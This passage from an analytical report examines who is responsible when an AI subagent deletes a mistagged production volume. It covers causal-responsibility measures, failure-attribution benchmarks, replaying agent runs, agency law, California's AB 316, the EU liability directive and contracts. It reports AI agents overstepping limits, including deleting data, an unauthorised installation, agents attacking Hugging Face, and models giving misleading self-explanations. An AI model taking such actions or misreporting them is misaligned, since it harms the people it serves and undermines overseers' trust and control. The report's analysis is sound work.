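An act that is not a cause has a degree of responsibility of 0. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, each vote for the winner is decisive without any other vote changing, so $k=0$ and each of those voters has a degree of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other people have to switch sides before any one vote is decisive, so $k=5$ and each voter's degree is 1/6.

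A simple version of the mistagged-volume case needs six conditions. Let $R$ stand for the engineer's request, $T$ for the wrong tag, $P$ for the permission to delete and $B$ for the lack of a backup. Let $W$ mean that the orchestrator's order treated "unused" as "unattached", and $H$ that the subagent would have done the same by itself. The company loses its data if

$$R \wedge T \wedge P \wedge B \wedge (W \vee H).$$

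Suppose all six are true. Changing the request ($R$) alone would have saved the data, so it has a degree of 1. The same is true of the wrong tag, the permission and the missing backup. Changing the rewording ($W$) alone would not have helped, because the subagent would have made the same choice. The outcome depends on $W$ once $H$ is changed, and that one prior change gives the rewording a degree of 1/2.

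The measure therefore counts the rewording as a contributor, unlike the but-for test. It still gives the request and the wrong tag the same score, which few people would accept as a judgement of fault. Oddly, it would also give the vendor's product a lower score for each way of making a mistake if the product had more of them. If the subagent had five separate habits that would each have led it to the same volume, the rewording's degree would drop to 1/6.

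The result also depends on how one builds the model. The order was explicit, so the subagent never had to rely on its habitual reading of "unused". That habit is therefore more like Billy's late rock than an extra vote. In a model that records whose rock hit the bottle, Chockler and Halpern give Suzy 1/2 and Billy 0. By analogy, the rewording would keep its 1/2 and the subagent's habit would get 0.

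Chockler and Halpern measure blame separately, to account for what a person knew. A person's degree of blame is their degree of responsibility averaged over the situations they thought possible. In their example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner. Only one rifle has live bullets, and none of the marksmen knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

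Suppose the engineer thought there was a 1% chance that the clean-up would include a mistagged production volume, and a 10% chance that such a volume had no backup. If the other conditions were certain, the engineer's degree of blame would be $0.01 \times 0.1 = 0.001$. A manager who had refused to pay for snapshots knew there was no backup, so their degree of blame for that decision would be 0.01. The numbers are invented, but the tenfold difference comes from the manager's knowledge and seems about right. Chockler and Halpern add that what people should have known may matter more in legal arguments than what they did know. By that standard, the colleague who applied the tag could have a much higher degree of blame, even though they believed the tag was correct.

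Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, reviews a refinement that considers what is normal, because this affects what people call a cause. Since clean-up requests are more routine than wrong tags, the refinement would presumably favour the tag as the cause. None of this settles who was morally at fault, because Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out people's intentions and the other actions open to them, both of which they say seem necessary for moral questions.

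### Software that looks for the cause

An agent's record can run to hundreds of steps, and researchers have tried to automate the search for the one that went wrong. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark for this called Who&When. It contains 184 failures from 127 systems of cooperating agents, and human experts marked the agent and step responsible for each. They looked for the decisive error, meaning the earliest mistake that meets a but-for test, in that correcting it would have turned the failure into a success.

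*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the benchmark. An agent retrieves a table of films at step 12. At step 16, another agent makes the decisive error when it compares two rankings and overlooks *Demon Slayer*, although the table includes it. So at step 19, the system answers that the rankings share five films, when they share six.

When Zhang and colleagues introduced Who&When, their best results were 53.5% for naming the right agent and 14.2% for naming the exact step. By October 2026, Deng and colleagues had reached 72.3% and 52.7%. Their software maps how each step used information from earlier ones, traces suspicious steps forwards and backwards, and uses a model to choose between the candidates.

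Some of the progress comes from better models. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, simply prompted several recent models, apparently on half of the benchmark. The best identified the right step in 52% of the shorter runs and 39% of the longer ones. The method can also make a large difference. Luo, Ling and Fang (2026), in *CoLFA*, tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the longer runs. Its accuracy ranged from 3% when it read the whole record at once to 36% with a method that examines the record over several rounds.

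The table gives the highest step accuracy that these and two other sources report on different kinds of failure.

| Failures | Source of the result | Exact step named |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, 184 failures | Deng and colleagues | 52.7% |
| TraceElephant, the 220 runs with full inputs | Chen and colleagues | 33.3% |
| LongRCA, 1,140 runs averaging 156 steps | Luo and colleagues | 23.6% |
| Who&When Pro, 6,257 failures with planted errors | Duan and colleagues | 90.9% |

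The last figure comes from artificial failures, so it doesn't show that the problem is solved. *ReCast* (2026) explains that Who&When Pro was built by taking successful runs, planting an error in each, and keeping those that then failed. This makes it certain which step caused each failure, but the planted errors may also be easy to recognise. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) found them with a simple statistical method that compares words and word fragments, without a language model. The same method identified the right step in only 27.1% of the natural failures in TraceElephant, though it had far fewer of those to learn from.

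Even 52.7% may understate what the software can do, because the answer keys are debatable. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that three experts who independently marked 289 runs disagreed about the step responsible in up to about 60% of cases. One expert might think an agent should have searched the web first, while another might accept its decision to start by writing code. The paper concludes that many failures have several reasonable explanations, and that benchmarks that accept only one answer mark other good answers as wrong. A company investigating a loss could ask for several candidate causes and the reasons for each.

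Benchmarks also use different rules for attributing failures, so the vendor and the company in the mistagged-volume case could each cite a respectable one. The Who&When rule would probably point to the orchestrator's rewording, if correcting it would have saved the volume. Chen and colleagues attribute the failure to a later agent if that agent had the job of catching the earliest mistake and didn't. Their rule would point to the subagent if its job included checking what it was about to delete.

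Handovers are a promising place to look for either mistake. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) uses a model to judge whether each agent introduced, passed on or repaired an error. In the paper's example, a program correctly finds that Braintree and Honolulu are the US presidential birthplaces farthest apart, but the next agent misreads this as Honolulu and Quincy. Tracing which steps depended on which gave mixed results, but judging how each agent used its information raised step accuracy by 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points. Such a check might flag the orchestrator for turning "unused" into "unattached", and the subagent for relying on a tag it hadn't verified.

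These systems probably wouldn't identify the wrong tag as the cause, because they choose a step from the agents' record and the colleague applied the tag months before that record began. The record also omits the decisions not to take snapshots and not to require approval. A company that used only this software would therefore always blame an agent. The benchmarks also consist mostly of wrong answers and failed programming tasks, so they are weak evidence of how well the software would explain a deletion.

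### Asking the agent

The PocketOS agent's "confession" is weak evidence of why the agent deleted the volume, even though the text reads like an admission from somebody who knew better.

*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that a model produces such an explanation in a separate computation, after answering. That computation may not use whatever led to the original decision, and the model could build a plausible story from the answer alone. The PocketOS agent could have written the same text whether it had misunderstood the rules, given them too little weight or not used them at all.

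An agent's account of an incident can also change depending on how it is questioned. The agent that Cuadros and Maiga studied first reported its unauthorised installation as a technical failure caused by missing software. In a later structured interview, it called the installation a policy violation. Cuadros and Maiga treated both accounts as self-reports and used the logs to establish the facts.

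Self-explanations aren't worthless, though. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether they help to predict what a model will do next. They gave 18 models yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and collected their answers and explanations. Other models then predicted the answers to slightly different questions, with and without seeing the explanation. If $A_0$ is the accuracy without it and $A_1$ the accuracy with it, the score is

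$$\frac{A_1-A_0}{1-A_0}.$$

An explanation that raised accuracy from 70% to 79% would score 30%, because it gained 9 of the 30 percentage points available. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. Each model's own explanations also helped more than those written by other models, including stronger ones, which suggests that models have some information about themselves that outsiders lack.

But between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models got the next answer wrong. GPT-5.2, for example, chose to let a car drive on into four men instead of swerving into four women, and its explanation cited a preference for not intervening. With the men and women swapped, it chose to swerve. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) found that models left out factors that had changed their decisions and stressed others that had little influence.

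These experiments used short decisions, so the percentages may not apply to an agent explaining a deletion after a long task, but they do suggest treating its explanation as a lead to check. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes comparing what agents report with independent records. For example, if an agent says it ruled out a network fault, the records can be checked for a network test. If the subagent says it confirmed that the volume was abandoned, its tool calls should include a query that could have confirmed this. If it says it trusted the tag, the log can show that it read the tag, but not how much the tag influenced its decision.

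### Replaying the run

An investigator can also test an explanation by running the agent again with one thing changed. For example, they could give the subagent the engineer's exact words instead of the orchestrator's order and see whether it still deletes the volume. The result would replace the "unclear" entry in the but-for table.

One replay proves little, because a model's output can vary from run to run, and *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that its explanations can vary too. The investigator needs many replays of each version. Suppose the subagent deletes the volume in 14 of 20 runs with the orchestrator's order, and in 3 of 20 with the engineer's words. The rates are 70% and 15%, with 95% confidence intervals of roughly 48–85% and 5–36%. That would be good evidence that the rewording made the deletion more likely, but not inevitable, since the subagent left the volume intact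 in six of the runs with the orchestrator's order.

Restoring the state of the system is harder. The production volume no longer exists, so the subagent can't choose it again. If somebody has since corrected the company's tags or narrowed the subagent's permissions, a replay may end harmlessly and make the subagent look more careful than it was. The vendor may also have changed the model or the prompt. Because the request is destructive, nobody should rerun it in a live account.

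The investigator therefore has to recreate the setup in a test account, using a dummy volume with the original's name, tag and history. Any missing detail could change the result. For example, if a production server had been using the real volume until that morning and the copy doesn't show this, the subagent lacks a clue that might have stopped it. A company can build an accurate copy only if it kept the records listed at the start, including the exact versions of the model, prompt and tools.

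Chen and colleagues had all of this, because they saved a working copy of the system with every failure. Their investigating software could restart a run at a suspicious step and test the effect of a different input. This raised its accuracy at identifying the responsible step only modestly, from 30.3% to 33.3%, and few companies could match those conditions after a real loss. Even perfect replays would measure only how often the subagent tends to delete the volume, not whether it would have left the volume intact that afternoon if it had received the engineer's own words.

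## Who is legally liable for the loss

The company's clients kept records on the deleted volume, and some of them want compensation. The company might reply that it is not liable because it authorised the subagent to clean up staging, and the subagent exceeded this authority by deleting a production volume. This defence works only if the subagent was an agent in the legal sense, it exceeded its authority, and a principal is not liable whenever an agent does so.

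### Why exceeding authority is a poor defence

Under section 1.01 in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), agency arises when one person agrees that another will act on their behalf and under their control, and the other consents. A person can be a company for this purpose, but not a piece of software. Powell, in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*, quotes the Restatement's commentary, which classes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". The subagent is therefore a tool in law, and the company can't defend itself by arguing that the subagent exceeded its authority.

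Air Canada tried a similar argument after its chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after booking. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. In 2024, a British Columbia tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" (quoted in California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *AB 316 (Krell)*, 2025) and ordered the airline to pay the passenger about 812 Canadian dollars. The case was small and concerned wrong information, not lost data, but the reasoning would apply equally to a deletion.

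*Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) discusses *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 American case in which two lawyers cited court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The judge punished the lawyers and their firm. OpenAI bore no responsibility, because the lawyers had the duty to give the court accurate information.

It is also unclear whether the subagent exceeded its authority, since a reasonable agent might have relied on the company's own tag. If the company argued that its software should not have relied on the tag, the clients' lawyers would ask why the company let it delete volumes without approval.

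The company could still be liable if a human assistant had deleted the volume and plainly exceeded their authority. Authority matters most for contracts. The company might have to pay for extra storage that the assistant ordered without permission if its own conduct had led the seller to reasonably believe the assistant could place the order. Torts are wrongs, such as careless damage, that the law compensates without any contract. An employer is liable for torts that employees commit within the scope of their employment. Section 7.07 of the Restatement defines this scope as work the employer assigned or conduct under the employer's control. It excludes an independent course of conduct that the employee does not intend to serve any purpose of the employer. The Arizona court in *Engler v. Gulf Interstate* applied much the same test to an employee who had driven carelessly on a work trip.

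An employee can break instructions and still make the employer liable. Gabison and Xian give the example of a taxi driver who hits a pedestrian while carrying a passenger. The taxi company may have to pay, even though it never authorised the driver to hit anyone. Dalley's *A Theory of Agency Law* explains such rules by the principle that the law lets people act through others but ensures that they don't escape the consequences of that choice. An agent owes the principal a duty to stay within the authority they were given. If the agent breaches that duty, the principal may have a claim against the agent, but the victim keeps the claim against the principal.

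A human assistant who deleted the wrong volume during a clean-up would almost certainly be acting within the scope of employment. The PocketOS agent is a slightly harder case because nobody asked it to look for a token, but it was still trying to finish its task. The company would have a stronger argument that an agent acted outside that scope if an attacker's instructions, hidden in a file, had made it drop its task. Even then, the test depends on what the employee intended, and a court would first have to decide what intent means for software.

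The company's defence is therefore weak, but treating the subagent as a tool also causes a problem for the clients. They might have had an easier case if an employee had deleted the volume, because an employer is liable for an employee's carelessness even if the employer was careful. Software can't be careless in the legal sense, so the only carelessness the company can answer for is its own. The clients would have to show that the company was negligent, perhaps because it trusted a tag that nobody checked, or that somebody had supplied a defective product.

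### Tool, agent or person

Legal scholars disagree about whether to close this gap, and how. *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), by Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, proposes treating AI programs as risky agents. According to Desai and Riedl, who criticise the proposal, Ayres and Balkin would expect software not to be negligent and would presume that it intends the foreseeable consequences of its actions. A court could then compare the subagent's deletion with what a careful engineer would have done, without asking what the software intended.

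Desai and Riedl object that such language leads people to credit software with human abilities. They fear this could result in legal personhood for software and liability shields for the people behind it. But they acknowledge that Ayres and Balkin accept that software has no intentions and see the real question as who should be responsible for using it. The disagreement is therefore partly about vocabulary. Desai and Riedl propose using agency law as a specification for engineers. This might prevent some deletions, but it would not help a court decide who pays for one that has already happened.

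Gabison and Xian's analysis is more useful for that purpose because they apply existing legal rules to each party. A principal may be liable for negligent selection if it chose an agent without reasonable checks, or for negligent supervision if it failed to monitor the agent. The law requires more supervision for riskier tasks. An agent that orders materials for a public library needs closer supervision than one that books a holiday, and an agent that can permanently delete disks presumably needs close supervision too. They also think vicarious liability, which makes employers liable for what their employees do at work, may suit software better as it becomes more autonomous.

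The vendor's liability depends on whether a court treats its software as a product or a service. The maker of a defective product is usually liable however careful it was, whereas a service provider is usually liable only if it was negligent. Gabison and Xian say that the classification remains a question of fact in each case. They add that when several parties contributed to a loss and a court can't separate their shares, it may hold each of them liable for the whole amount. If a system is so opaque that nobody can explain the failure, a court may also infer negligence from the loss itself, which would help clients who have no access to the agents' logs.

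Under section 3.15 of the Restatement, an agent may appoint a subagent only with authority to do so, and is responsible to the principal for the subagent's conduct. If the orchestrator and the storage subagent were people, the orchestrator would have to answer to the company for the deletion. But they are programs, so neither can pay. Gabison and Xian also point out that placing liability on the orchestrator alone would give nobody a reason to improve the subagents.

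The rule could matter if companies held these positions. If the vendor had agreed to manage storage on the company's behalf and had hired a second firm to do the deletions, the vendor might be responsible to the company for the second firm's mistake. The vendor would probably reply that it was an independent contractor or had only supplied software. Courts would look at the contract and how much control the company had over the work.

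Powell would go further and recognise autonomous systems as persons. Powell argues that the Restatement's commentary was written for simpler programs that merely follow their programming, and notes that it describes programs as tools only "at present". If courts will not recognise autonomous systems directly, Powell suggests using a software-controlled limited liability company with no human members. The law already treats such companies as persons, although state legislatures could amend their statutes to prevent this.

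Legal personhood for the subagent would do little for the clients. They could sue it, but as with a bond, they could collect only what somebody had set aside for it. The company might also argue that only the subagent, as a separate person, owed the debt. That could leave the clients worse off than if the subagent were the company's tool.

American courts have not chosen between these approaches. In April 2026, Venable's *Rogue AI Agents Won’t Be Testifying—You Will* reported that they had yet to rule definitively on whether a company is liable for what an AI agent does outside its intended limits. Venable also describes an early ruling in *Amazon v. Perplexity*, a dispute about a shopping agent that used Amazon's site. The court indicated that Amazon's ban on automated access could make the agent's access unauthorised, even if the user had asked for it. The user's permission may therefore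 be no defence if an agent damages somebody else's system. The mistagged volume was in the company's own account, so the ruling would be of little use in that case.

### California's AB 316

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), in force since January 2026, applies to lawsuits against anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. These defendants may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still use any other defence, including evidence about causation and foreseeability, and can present evidence that somebody else was at fault.

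If the clients sued both the company and the vendor in California, the law would affect their arguments as follows.

| Argument | Does AB 316 bar it? |
|---|---|
| Company: the subagent deleted the volume by itself, so we are not liable | Yes |
| Vendor: nobody could have expected a production volume to have a "staging" tag | No, because it concerns foreseeability |
| Vendor: the engineer would have approved the deletion anyway, so the missing prompt made no difference | No, because it concerns causation |
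| Vendor: the company applied the wrong tag and kept no snapshots | No, because it concerns the fault of others |

The Assembly committee's analysis explains that the law doesn't change the basis for liability or make anyone liable without fault. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) states that plaintiffs must still prove every element of their case, and that no defendant was known to have succeeded with the defence the law bars.

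The version of the bill that the committees examined did not include the list of surviving arguments. TechNet, a technology industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce objected that courts might read that version as excluding all evidence about an AI system, even evidence relevant to causation, foreseeability or other parties' fault. The final text protects those three kinds of evidence.

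The barred defence may be hard to separate from the permitted ones. A vendor that says "we could not have foreseen that the model would ignore its instructions" is arguing about foreseeability, but comes close to saying that the model acted by itself. An earlier analysis, quoted in the Assembly committee's, predicted that defendants would argue that an AI had acted unforeseeably, and described the bill as an attempt to rule out that argument. But the law as passed expressly allows evidence about foreseeability. A court could reasonably let the vendor show which failures it had tested for and how rare they were, but reject the bare claim that AI is unpredictable.

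AB 316 also covers only defendants who developed, modified or used the AI. Railway did none of these with the agent that deleted PocketOS's data, so the law would not prevent it from blaming a "rogue customer AI" in court. Cursor and Anthropic could not use that defence, and neither could PocketOS if one of its rental firms sued it.

A pending case may show how far a developer's own choices can make it liable. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 after the company's experimental agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office relies on the state's laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. The claims rest on OpenAI's own conduct and do not depend on treating the agents as wrongdoers. The state alleges that OpenAI tested models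 it knew to be dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight, which made the attack "entirely foreseeable", and that it misled the public about its safeguards. The state wants court orders and civil penalties. Even a win would leave open whether a developer owes compensation to a business whose own agent deletes its data.

### The European directive

The European Union has gone further than California by making producers of defective software liable even if they were not careless. An injured person will have to show that the product was defective and caused the damage. These rules are due to apply from 9 December 2026, so no court has tested them.

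The recitals of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which explain the purpose of its binding articles, treat software as a product even when a customer uses it over the internet, and the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. A product must provide the safety that the public is entitled to expect, and a manufacturer can't meet this standard just by listing everything that might go wrong. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this behaviour causes. A product also stays within the manufacturer's control for as long as the manufacturer can update it, so a vendor could not easily escape liability for a dangerous new prompt by arguing that the defect arose after the sale.

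These rules seem to suit the storage subagent well, but they don't cover most production databases. The directive compensates for destroyed data, including the cost of restoring it. Recital 22 excludes data used for professional purposes, even if people also use it privately. That would exclude PocketOS's reservation records and the company's business records on the deleted volume. The directive also compensates only natural persons, not companies.

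Suppose, though, that the volume also held family photographs that private customers had uploaded. A customer who lost them might have a claim against the vendor, or against the company if its photo service was defective. A customer who still had copies on a phone might have no loss, because under the recitals destroyed data doesn't automatically count as a material loss if the owner can retrieve it for free. A photographer who used the same pictures to advertise would have no claim for them.

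Recital 22 doesn't specify whose purpose matters. The owner's purpose seems the better reading, but a court may have to settle this. If the company's purpose counted, even the family photographs could be said to serve a professional purpose, since the company stored them as part of its business, and the directive would protect hardly anything that people keep in the cloud.

Pure economic loss, meaning financial loss without any damage the directive covers, doesn't trigger liability either. If PocketOS's customers in Europe had been unable to find bookings and turned drivers away, a driver who paid more for another car would probably have no claim under the directive. Businesses and individuals can still bring claims under other national laws on contract or fault, which the directive leaves in place.

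### Why the contract often decides

Disputes between businesses usually begin with the contract. Gabison and Xian recommend that providers and users agree in advance how to divide liability, partly because providers can't predict how customers will deploy an agent. Desai and Riedl expect the terms for AI agents to resemble ordinary software terms, which disclaim any promise that the software will work perfectly. AWS's guidance for its cost-management agent goes further and makes customers responsible for every action taken through their use of the service.

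Many software contracts also cap the vendor's liability, often at the fees the customer paid over the previous year. A vendor that charges $2,000 a month will not usually accept unlimited liability for losing its customers' databases, and without a cap it would have to charge more or buy more insurance. But a court may refuse to apply a cap to fraud, deliberate wrongdoing or gross negligence, depending on the jurisdiction and the contract's wording.

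A business might try to avoid the contract by suing in tort. In the United States, the economic loss rule often prevents this. The details vary by state, but a person who has suffered only financial loss, without injury or damage to other property, generally can't recover it through a claim for negligence or a defective product. The usual justification is that businesses can negotiate over such losses and set their prices accordingly. If a tort claim were always available, a business could use it to get around the cap it had negotiated.

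The rule also limits claims by people who have no contract with the party at fault. One deleted database can cost the company, its clients, the clients' customers and so on money, and courts are reluctant to make a defendant compensate all of them. The rule is harsher on these outsiders than on contracting parties because they never had a chance to negotiate with the defendant.

American courts have not settled whether deleted data counts as property. If it does, deleting it might be property damage, which is outside the economic loss rule, but if it doesn't, the cost of recreating it is only a financial loss. The company's lawyers would argue that a database is property.

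### Who could claim for the volume

The company has lost its own data and the business that depended on it. Its clients have lost the use of their records. These losses lead to different legal claims, which face different obstacles.

| Claim | Likely basis | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Company against vendor | Breach of contract, or a defective product | The disclaimer, the cap and the company's own mistakes |
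| Company against model developer | Negligence or a defective product | No direct contract, and the economic loss rule |
| Company against AWS | Breach of contract | AWS carried out a valid request |
| Clients against company | Breach of contract, or negligence | The cap in the clients' contracts |
| Clients against vendor | Negligence or a defective product | No direct contract, and the economic loss rule |

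The clients' claim against the company is probably the strongest. If the company promised to keep their records safe, it may be liable for breaking that promise whether a person, a program or a fire destroyed them. The subagent's authority would then not affect the claim. If the contract promised only reasonable care, the clients would need to show that the company had been careless, and could cite the missing snapshots as evidence.

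The company's claim against the vendor is weaker. It could argue that a reasonably designed product would have asked for approval before a permanent deletion. Gabison and Xian explain that a common test for design defects requires the claimant to show that a safer, practical alternative existed. AWS's own operations agent, which will not delete a server or a database table, is good evidence that one did. But the vendor would reply that a colleague at the company applied the wrong tag and that its managers chose not to take snapshots. Under the comparative negligence rules that Gabison and Xian describe, most courts reduce compensation by the claimant's share of the fault, or refuse it if the claimant was mostly to blame.

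A hypothetical example shows how much the caps can matter. Suppose the company loses $300,000 and its clients lose $200,000. The clients' contracts limit what the company owes them to $60,000 in total, and each client has lost more than its own limit. The vendor's contract limits its liability to one year's fees, or $24,000. If both the company and the vendor have broken their contracts and the courts enforce the caps, the losses are divided as follows.

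| Party | Original loss | Receives | Pays | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clients | $200,000 | $60,000 | – | $140,000 |
| Company | $300,000 | $24,000 | $60,000 | $336,000 |
| Vendor | – | – | $24,000 | $24,000 |

The vendor bears less than 5% of the total, however badly its orchestrator reworded the request. After paying its clients, the company is $360,000 out of pocket. If a court found the vendor responsible for a tenth of that, its share would be $36,000, already above the cap. An expensive investigation into whether the rewording or the wrong tag contributed more to the loss might therefore not change what the vendor pays.

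The result could change if the company persuaded a court to set the cap aside. It might argue, for example, that selling an agent that permanently deletes disks without asking was gross negligence. The vendor would answer that the company chose to let the agent delete volumes without approval. The court would have to decide how much care the law requires from each of them, which neither the Restatement nor AB 316 specifies.

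## Arguments over who should bear responsibility

A court deciding how much care each party owed, or a manager deciding whether to discipline the engineer, needs some view of who ought to answer for a loss like this one. People usually argue from one of four principles: responsibility should fall on the party that consented to the risk, the one that benefits from the activity, the one that controlled what happened, or the one that could have prevented the loss at the lowest cost. In the mistagged-volume case, the four principles point to different parties.

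### Consent

The engineer asked for the clean-up and let an agent do it. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), explains that this usually makes the operator of a machine responsible, because running it as the manufacturer specified means accepting responsibility for the results. Someone who burns down their house with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) similarly argues that an AI agent has to shield the user from harm, but the user has the final responsibility for using the whole chain of services.

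However, people can consent only to risks they know something about. The engineer accepted that the agent might remove a staging volume somebody still wanted, but had no reason to think production data was at risk. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) notes that users know best how they will use an AI system, but may not know about weaknesses that others have found further back in the supply chain.

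The vendor could reply that the engineer knew the agent could permanently delete disks and could have asked for a list first. That criticism is fair to someone who has run such clean-ups for a year, but less fair to an employee whose manager told them to use the agent. Amazon had a target for how many developers should use AI every week, so refusing may not have been a realistic choice there.

It is also hard to tell who consented when the person making a request doesn't run the agent. In the mail server case in *Agents of Chaos*, the owner had agreed to run the agent but had not asked for the deletion. The people and agents in that study often treated the owner as responsible anyway, although the agents did not reliably act as if they answered to the owner.

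### Benefit

The company saves staff time whenever the subagent does a clean-up, and it chose to let the subagent delete volumes without approval. It would be unfair for the company to keep the savings and leave the losses to its clients, who had no say in that choice. *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) reports that regulators also want the deployer, not the model's vendor, to be responsible.

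Practitioners cited in the same paper object that deployers struggle to oversee every agent and decision. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* points out that deployers are also often smaller and less technically capable than developers. But a company that can't supervise all its agents can run fewer of them, or withhold permission to delete anything.

A more serious problem with the principle is that nearly everyone benefits. The vendor collects its fee, the model developer charges for its model, and AWS rents out the storage. If responsibility followed profit, AWS might owe more than the vendor that built the orchestrator. Benefit is a good reason to make the company compensate its clients, but a poor guide to who was at fault. The principle does count in the engineer's favour, since the savings go to the company.

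### Control

The vendor wrote the orchestrator's standing instructions, and we assume it also runs the orchestrator. The vendor therefore had more control than anyone else over whether the orchestrator passed "unused" to the subagent as a question to investigate or an order to carry out.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, uses a term from the study of organisations, "zone of indifference", for the range of instructions a subordinate carries out without thinking critically about them. In a long chain of agents with wide zones, a small misunderstanding can pass all the way down because each agent acts as "an unthinking router". The paper proposes that agents question requests that look safe but are ambiguous in context. The vendor could add such a step to the orchestrator, but the engineer couldn't.

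The vendor might point out that none of its staff saw the request or chose the orchestrator's words, but it did choose how the orchestrator handles requests in general. It could have made the orchestrator pass on the engineer's own words or state its assumption that "unused" meant "unattached", and it could have tested the orchestrator on a thousand vague requests. Matthias thinks that such test statistics don't help decide who is responsible, because they don't guarantee that a machine won't err. But even without a guarantee, test results can show a vendor that its product often turns vague requests into deletions, and the vendor can then make it ask for clarification more often.

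The model developer has a different kind of control, because it can change how the model tends to behave in every product that uses it. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) argues that existing rules stop too early by tracing responsibility only from provider to deployer to overseer. It borrows Bruno Latour's argument that a killing with a gun is the action of the person and the gun together. On this view, responsibility for what an agent does also extends to the people whose judgement is built into the model.

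But a developer supplies the same model to thousands of products. A model that paused before every doubtful deletion would suit this company and annoy people who routinely delete test files. The developer also shares control over how the model behaves. A vendor can add its own checks, anyone with an open-weight model can retrain it, and in the SNARE benchmark the choice of product explained more of the variation in overstepping than the choice of model. It is easier to defend a narrower duty, which is to test how the model handles vague, destructive requests and tell customers the results, because they can't see how the developer trained it. If the developer knew about a weakness and didn't disclose it, much of the responsibility would return to the developer.

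### Cheapest prevention

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should often place a loss on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. For permanent deletions, that may be the infrastructure provider.

Suppose that each of the seven volumes costs $40 a month to store. Keeping all of them for 48 hours after deletion would cost about $19. Having the engineer spend ten minutes checking each volume, at $60 an hour, would cost $70. The delay would also protect against a mistake in the request, the rewording or the tag, provided that somebody noticed in time. Railway introduced a delay of this length a week after the PocketOS deletion, so it could evidently bear the cost.

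AWS can reasonably answer that it already sold the protection and the company didn't switch it on. If AWS had to pay for such losses, careful customers would subsidise careless ones through higher prices. Some customers also need data deleted immediately, for example because it is private. AWS could address most of these objections by keeping every deleted volume for two days unless the customer opted out, and a customer who opted out would have made a deliberate choice.

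A comparison of precautions should include how reliably each one works, not just how little effort it takes. The colleague could have prevented the loss with even less effort by typing the right tag, but people will always make some typing mistakes. The principle is also more useful for deciding who should act next time than who did wrong this time. AWS could have good reason to change its default without owing the company anything for carrying out a valid request.

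### Whether a click transfers responsibility

Suppose the company had required approval, and the engineer had clicked "yes" to a list of seven volumes. The vendor would compare the click to a signature, which usually binds people even if they haven't read the contract. But a signature binds partly because the other side relies on it. Claude Code's users approve nearly all permission prompts, and a vendor that knows this can't reasonably rely on a click as proof that somebody made a decision.

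The company may also know that its engineers approve requests without reviewing them properly. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends tracking how often people reject or change an agent's actions and how quickly they respond. Few rejections may be a sign of rubber-stamping, and very short response times may be a sign of fatigue. If a company's records show that its engineers reject 1% of requests and take two seconds over each, it has little excuse for relying on their approval to protect production data.

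Approving an agent's action carries more responsibility when the person could see what mattered, had time to look, and could refuse without trouble. An engineer who had all afternoon to review a list of seven items, saw the name "prod-bookings" on it, and approved it anyway should answer for much of the loss. One who saw only IDs and "staging" tags had no real chance to prevent the damage.

Matthias raises a deeper objection to making a human checker responsible. If a competent person could check everything a machine did, nobody would need the machine. This objection is strong for agents that make thousands of decisions an hour but weaker for the clean-up, because reviewing seven volumes takes much less time than searching a whole account for them.

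The design of the approval system also matters. IMDA suggests keeping approval requests short but clear about the risk, and asking for a written reason before a high-risk action. It describes CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese company Tencent, which explains complex commands and their side effects in plain language. In CodeBuddy, permission to edit files lasts for one session, but permission to run a shell command can be permanent for a project. A click in March could still count as approval in June, after the user has forgotten it. CodeBuddy asks again if a later command looks suspicious, but a routine deletion of a correctly tagged volume probably wouldn't look suspicious.

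Tomašev and colleagues also propose interrupting people only when a task is critical or uncertain, to avoid approval fatigue. The production volume's tag matched, so the subagent had no obvious reason to be uncertain, and a rule based on uncertainty alone would have let the deletion through. Requiring approval for permanent actions would have stopped it.

### Blaming the nearest person

An engineer who approved an uninformative list could still take most of the blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who had little control over an automated system but is blamed when it fails. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology.

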